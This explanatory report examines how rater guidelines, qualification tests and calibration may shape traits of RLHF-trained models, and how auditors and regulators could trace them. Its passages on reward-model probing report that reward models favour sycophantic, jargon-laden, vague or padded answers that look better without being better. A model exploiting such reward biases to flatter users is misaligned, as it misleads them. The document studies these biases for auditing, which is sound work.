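A trait that a model learns from example answers may still come from hired people and their instructions. OpenAI's raters both wrote and compared answers for InstructGPT, and Meta gave its answer writers priorities to follow. If a trait appears during fine-tuning on example answers, comparisons are not its immediate source, but guidelines or qualification tests may still have shaped it. Language models wrote a sizeable part of the examples for the models that Yang and colleagues studied, so the instructions given to those language models could matter too.

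How hard a developer optimises the reward can matter as much as what raters chose. Singhal and colleagues kept the same WebGPT reward model but tripled the penalty for departing from the starting model, and the average answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120. This removed about 85% of the increase in length without changing any labels. Raters may also reinforce a trait they don't care about. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee found in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that training can amplify a trait that merely accompanies better answers.

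Written policies can change a model's behaviour without any ratings. OpenAI first responded to the problems with the GPT-4o update by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This fixed much of the problem before the company had restored the old model. In the experiment on assertiveness, one-sentence hidden instructions changed how confident the answers sounded. Someone who sees ChatGPT add a caveat to an answer about two medicines cannot tell whether it came from raters' preferences, the Model Spec or the system prompt.

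### What would tie a trait to rater training?

The missing experiment on guidelines would randomly assign raters to groups that judge the same answers under different instructions. It would need one more stage, in which the developer trains the same starting model on each group's labels, with the same prompts and penalty, and then counts how often each finished model shows the trait in answers it writes freely.

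In an invented example, the starting model mentions uncertainty in 40% of its answers about medicines. Training on labels collected under the old guidelines raises this to 55%, while training on labels collected under new guidelines that reward honest uncertainty raises it to 70%. Preference training under the old guidelines accounts for 15 points of the increase, and the change in guidelines accounts for the other 15. A developer who only compared the model before and after training on the new labels would wrongly attribute all 30 points to the new guidelines.

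The developer should repeat each training run and try more than one penalty weight, since a difference that appears at only one setting may come more from the optimisation than from the raters. The same design can measure the effect of a qualification test or a calibration session if the developer keeps the guidelines fixed.

No published study has traced a model's length, confidence or agreement to a particular guideline, test or calibration practice. For length and agreement, researchers have evidence at every step from raters' choices to a trained model, although the last step is unreliable for agreement and several of the judgements came from users or programs. For confidence, only the first step has solid support.

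Nvidia told raters to consider comments in code, and this instruction may have taught a reward model to favour long or heavily formatted answers. However, the researchers had no comparison group, and their result is about the reward model rather than a finished model.

The other case does involve a finished model, OpenAI's summariser from 2019. The researchers blamed its habit of copying partly on their guidelines, but the habit nearly disappeared on Reddit posts when they started from a model that had already learned from human-written summaries. The guidelines may have led raters to reward copying, but whether the model copied depended heavily on what it had learned before raters compared its summaries.

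## Can rater procedures be audited?

OpenAI's researchers could connect their 2019 summariser's copying to their own guidelines because they had the guidelines, the labels and the model. Outsiders rarely have all three, but they can study the labels a developer releases, probe a reward model trained on them, or ask to inspect the guidelines, tests and records. Labels and reward models can show what raters rewarded, but finding out why requires the records and usually an experiment.

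### Reading preferences from released labels

In Constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles and an AI rater applies it to pairs of answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked in the other direction, from the labels back to a list. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
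2. A program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, at random.
4. A language model applies each principle to each pair. It votes for one answer or marks the principle as irrelevant, and the researchers compare the votes with the raters' choices.
5. The researchers drop principles that do not help to reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keep the best few.

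They then give the list to a language model and count how often it picks the same answers as the raters.

The method works on small artificial datasets. When the researchers labelled 30 pairs by three invented rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the recovered principles were often close to the real ones. They also took AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs each judged by four people, and reversed every majority label. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels on its own and 66% when given the recovered principles. On the original labels, the principles brought no improvement because GPT-4o already agreed with the raters. Real preference data look more like the original labels, so an auditor will often find it hard to show that a plausible list of principles explains them.

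The researchers tested individual principles on about 13,000 real choices and found differences between datasets. When one answer put neutrality ahead of information, raters in PRISM chose it 58% of the time, while visitors to Chatbot Arena chose it 41%.

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, started instead from seven categories of values drawn from the literature on ethics and human values. Five researchers assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. The team then trained a classifier on these assignments and ran it on three full datasets. Seeking information and gaining knowledge dominated all three, and justice and rights came last.

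Those results describe what people talked about rather than what raters preferred. In Anthropic's data, the classifier put 33.84% of the chosen answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones under knowledge, and 1.76% of each under justice and rights. One likely reason for the similarity is that the chosen and rejected records are identical up to the last reply, and the classifier read only the first 128 tokens. The researchers did not compare chosen and rejected answers for the other two datasets. An auditor could use this method to see which subjects a dataset neglects, but would learn almost nothing about the raters.

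Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separate the differences between answers from the raters' reactions to them. They first convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. Next, a language model reads five pairs on which a feature is strong and describes what sets the answers apart, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't track the feature. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

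P(rater prefers A) = logistic(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

Here β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice once length has been taken into account.

In Anthropic's data, an answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 percentage points less likely to win, and so was one that went along with a violent or illegal request. On Chatbot Arena, an answer that refused a request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. Across seven datasets, features like these captured on average about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing.

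Movva and colleagues also checked the features against reasons raters wrote in the Community Alignment dataset. At least one of a pair's active features matched the rater's stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for inactive features picked at random. The features clearly carry information, though the 33% chance rate means the matching was loose.

The first two steps need no labels, so a developer can run them before paying raters. They show which preferences a dataset could record. PRISM's answers differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with a sensitive question, while Community Alignment's differ more in content. If both answers about the two medicines always included the caveat, the labels could not reflect any guideline about caveats.

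An auditor still has to read the underlying pairs before believing a description. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that raters disliked the topic because it had nothing to do with the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

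Movva and colleagues also swapped the winner in up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs, choosing those in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the edited data picked the right answer on 46.2% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 8.9% before the change and 25% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the preference they found in the labels reached the reward model. It doesn't show where the preference came from, though in Chatbot Arena's case it fairly clearly came from the visitors themselves, who have no training or guidelines.

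### Probing the reward model

An auditor who has a reward model but not its training data can write pairs of answers that differ in one respect and see which answer in each pair scores higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that other side effects of rewriting, which both had been through, would largely cancel.

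Across the five features, the models preferred the exaggerated answer more than 60% of the time. Three people also judged each pair, and the models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. The four reward models disagreed with people about 15% of the time on lists, but more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

The researchers then looked for these features in the data used to train the four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A slight preference in the labels may therefore have become a much stronger one in the reward models, similar to what Singhal and colleagues found for length. The researchers call these choices human, but the Skywork dataset they come from also includes pairs that language models labelled. The probe can't trace the bias to particular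 raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly removes that limit by generating explanations for a reward model's scores and keeping those that hold up under controlled changes to the answers. From 50 pairs, it identified six suspected biases in one reward model, including biases toward features that make an answer look more complete or professional without improving it.

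A reward model's preference may come from the pretrained model it was built on rather than from the labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement and freedom.

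To find out whether preference data explained the difference, the researchers trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. The two came close together only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models built on a third base, Qwen, remained different even then. One-word answers are a narrow test, and a reward model's scores for full answers may depend more on the labels. Still, an auditor who finds a value in a reward model cannot assume that it came from the raters.

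### Why the procedure stays hidden

Nobody can tell from preference labels alone whether a pattern comes from the raters' own taste or from their instructions. Anthropic's data, for example, shows a 14-point penalty for uncertain or deflecting answers. The penalty probably reflects the raters' taste, because Anthropic largely let them follow their own intuitions. But OpenAI told the people evaluating InstructGPT that "It's not totally clear" was a bad reply to a question with a false premise, and raters who applied that instruction broadly could have produced a similar penalty.

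The same goes for the question about the two medicines. Suppose a released dataset shows that 55% of raters chose A, the answer with the caveat. At least four invented histories lead to that figure:

| What produced the 55% | Share choosing A without that step |
|---|---|
| Untested raters with no guideline on caveats simply prefer A | No step to remove |
| A qualification test favours candidates who like caveats | 48% |
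| A guideline persuades about one in seven of the raters who would have chosen B | 48% |
| The developer keeps only pairs on which three raters agree | 51.7% |

A developer who wanted fewer caveats would need a different fix for each cause. Rewriting the guideline would achieve little if the caveats came from the qualification test.

More labels collected under the same procedure would measure the 55% more precisely, but they would not show what raters would have chosen under a different one. Datasets collected under other procedures also differ in many other ways. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds that choices in MultiPref and PRISM favour politer answers while choices in general Chatbot Arena data hardly do, but rater instructions are only one possible reason for the difference.

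Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Several lists of principles may explain the same labels equally well, and raters may have used none of them. Their software displays a warning about this with every list it produces. Buyl and colleagues' measure of discretion has the same limit, since it shows which principles the choices favour but not who or what made raters favour them.

### Which datasets keep track of raters?

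Knowing which rater made each choice helps narrow down the causes of a preference. In Community Alignment, raters usually preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues tracked individual raters and estimated that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. That split suggests personal taste. If nearly every rater had favoured lists to the same degree, a shared guideline or calibration would be a more plausible cause, although a strict qualification test could also have selected raters who share that preference.

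An auditor can check whether a rater is consistent if the dataset has codes linking that person's choices, and whether raters disagree with each other if several of them judged the same answers.

| Dataset | Links choices by the same rater | Several raters judge the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Yes | Yes, two crowd workers and two experts |
| MT-Bench human judgements | Yes | Yes, with 292 items judged by both researchers and experts |
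| Community Alignment | Yes | Yes, at least ten people on 2,582 prompts |
| OpenAI's 2020 summarisation data | Yes | For some pairs |
| PRISM | Yes | No |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Yes | No, visitors write their own prompts |
| HelpSteer2 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | No | No |

Jha wanted to compare groups of raters in four datasets but could do so in only two, MultiPref and MT-Bench. HelpSteer2's individual ratings show how much raters disagreed on a pair, but not whether the same person repeatedly disagreed with the others.

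Even a dataset with both features reveals little about procedure unless it also records which guidelines each rater had and what happened in training.

### Inspecting the process

For that, an auditor needs the developer's own records:

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the guidelines, with dates and the raters who received it | Whether choices changed when the instructions did |
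| Test questions, expected answers and pass rates for each question | Whether the test selected for knowledge, care or agreement with the developer |
| Practice pairs, corrections and notes from calibration | Whether corrections removed mistakes or replaced raters' priorities |
| Every label by rater and time, before filtering | Which raters and opinions the developer removed |
| Pairs that the same rater judged twice | Whether a disagreement is a settled view or a lapse |

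The consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose also require varied wording and a random order of answers. Testing Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strain requires a history of what each rater had seen.

Pass rates for individual questions would be easy to share and especially useful, because an overall pass rate can't show whether rejected candidates missed questions about facts or about trade-offs.

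The written guidelines may not be the whole standard, since raters also learn from feedback, vendors and meetings. An auditor should therefore ask to see the chat channels and the vendor's training material, and talk to raters without a manager present.

An auditor could run a small test to see how much of the raters' standard is in the written guidelines. The auditor would hire comparable people, give them only the guidelines, and have them judge a sample of the developer's pairs. Suppose the developer's raters agree with one another 73% of the time. If the new raters agreed with them 72% of the time, the guidelines and ordinary skill would account for most of the standard. If they agreed only 62% of the time, something outside the guidelines, such as selection or calibration, would probably account for the gap.

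An auditor can compare ratings from before and after a guideline change if both the guidelines and the ratings are dated. If raters preferred answers with caveats 50% of the time under the old version and 55% under the new one, the new version is an obvious possible cause. However, developers often change the model, the vendor or the mix of prompts at the same time. Having raters judge the same pairs of answers before and after the change would rule out new answers as the cause, but not new raters or raters' growing experience.

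### A randomised test of two guidelines

Random assignment deals with these rival explanations. As in the missing experiment on guidelines, one group would get the old version and the other a version that rewards honest uncertainty. The auditor should use new raters who have passed the usual test and seen neither version. The auditor should also randomly assign them to the groups, so that the developer can't put its best people in one group. Both groups would practice the same amount, use separate chat rooms and judge the same pairs. The auditor would copy the labels before any filtering.

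Before the work starts, the auditor should list pairs on which the two versions are expected to lead to different choices, such as those where one answer has a caveat, and pairs on which they are expected to make no difference. If choices change on both kinds of pair, the new version probably did something besides reward uncertainty, perhaps making raters read more slowly.

Suppose the new version raises the share of raters choosing the answer with the caveat from 50% to 55%. With independent choices and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the auditor would need about 1,570 comparisons per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is about four times as many as for the ten-point shift in the earlier experiment, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

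Choices by one rater are correlated, however. With m choices per rater and a correlation of ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 choices per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each group needs about 5,400 comparisons. An auditor who overlooked this and collected only 1,570 per group, from about 31 raters each, would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change.

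| Comparisons per rater | Comparisons per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,300 | 230 |
| 50 | 5,400 | 108 |
| 200 | 17,000 | 86 |

Having the same raters judge more pairs soon stops helping. At this correlation, the auditor needs almost 80 raters per group, no matter how many pairs each one judges. OpenAI had about 40 raters for InstructGPT. An audit that split them into two equal groups could reliably detect a shift of about ten points, but not one of five.

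For a small team, the auditor could instead randomise the week in which each rater switches from the old guidelines to the new ones. The auditor can then compare each rater's choices before and after the switch, using colleagues who haven't switched yet to estimate what would have happened without it. Raters can't easily forget the new guidelines, so they can switch only from old to new.

The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. Suppose the guideline shifts choices by ten percentage points, but only on the tenth of pairs where a caveat could affect the choice. In a random sample of all pairs, the average shift would be one point, and detecting it would take about 39,000 independent comparisons per group. If the audit sampled only the relevant pairs, about 390 per group would be enough. An audit that samples at random and finds no effect may therefore have included too few relevant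 pairs.

A developer could study a qualification test by hiring a random sample of the candidates who failed, having them judge the same pairs as those who passed, and keeping the failed candidates' labels out of training. It could study calibration by randomly assigning raters to attend a session this month or next month.

### What developers disclose, and what they must

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's training and safety tests, when they release a major model, but these cards contain little about raters. In the card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic said it hires workers through data platforms to select preferences, evaluate safety and attack its models, and that it requires fair pay and safe working practices. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) lists material from users, "human trainers" and researchers among the sources of training data. Neither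 card includes the raters' guidelines, their tests or their rate of agreement.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they obtained and selected their training data. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for this. Providers who use the form have to describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data". This covers raters, but the form has no separate field for their instructions, tests or calibration, and a one-sentence answer saying that trained contractors annotated the data would probably be enough. Providers have to give their answer to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it.

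Providers must, however, publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment, so it includes preference data. But the template is about the data's sources, such as public datasets, web pages, users or other models, and has no field for raters or their guidelines. For high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, the Act requires technical documentation to cover "labelling procedures" where relevant.

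California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The law counts fine-tuning as training. Developers must describe the types of labels in a dataset and say whether they bought or licensed the data, whether they cleaned or modified it, and why. Disclosures about cleaning or modification might reveal some filtering. Developers don't have to say who applied the labels, what instructions those people followed or what test they took first.

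The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by academic researchers, covers rater procedures most directly. Its 2025 edition has separate indicators for data that people newly created for a model, the instructions those people received, and how the company treats data workers. The researchers can lower a company's score if it doesn't answer, but they can't force it to. In the first edition, in 2023, companies earned only 17% of the available points on data labour. The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

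| Source of disclosure | Who can see it | Raters | Their instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 | Public | Brief mention | No |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Authorities, on request | Yes, as part of annotation methods | Not specifically |
| EU training-data summary | Public | No | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Public | No, only types of labels | No |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Public, if companies answer | Yes | Yes |

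A developer can therefore meet its public duties in both places without publishing a line of its guidelines.

### Secrecy and confidential access

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of the process private. If a company published its live qualification test and gold questions, candidates could memorise the test answers and raters could spot the gold questions. Publishing the signs reviewers look for would help people hide their use of a chatbot.

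This argument is much weaker for guidelines and old tests. A company can release test questions after it retires them, as examination boards do. Google has published its long guidelines for search raters for years, although website owners have an incentive to exploit them. The parallel is imperfect because Google uses those ratings to help evaluate its search engine, not to directly set a page's position. But Nvidia published detailed guidelines along with the preference data it collected using them, and OpenAI published some of its guidelines for InstructGPT.

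Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing individual labels. Replacing names with random codes may not hide a rater's identity, because working hours, language and written explanations can reveal it. The prompts may also be real conversations, as in Project Lily. A developer can publish aggregate figures that expose no one, such as pass rates, agreement before and after filtering, and the share of labels it discarded. A detailed audit of individual raters' behavior would still require the individual records.

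Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety when it left dataset construction and training methods out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Good guidelines can take months of pilots and corrections, and a competitor could copy them quickly. That is a fair reason to delay publishing the guidelines, but it hardly applies to the pass rate on a rater test or the number of times a guideline changed.

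Confidential access would meet most of these objections. An auditor could work on the developer's premises or in a secure system, read the guidelines and labels there, and take away only agreed statistics. Financial auditors already see records that competitors would like to have, and the EU's form allows for regulators receiving information that the public cannot.

Readers would then have to trust an auditor whose evidence they couldn't see, and a developer that chose and paid the auditor could also choose which records to show. The auditor should therefore choose which projects and weeks to examine, compare the files with what raters say they received, and decide in advance which results to publish. For the test of two guidelines, the auditor would publish the difference between the groups, its margin of error and the number of raters who dropped out, even if the results were unfavorable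 to the developer.
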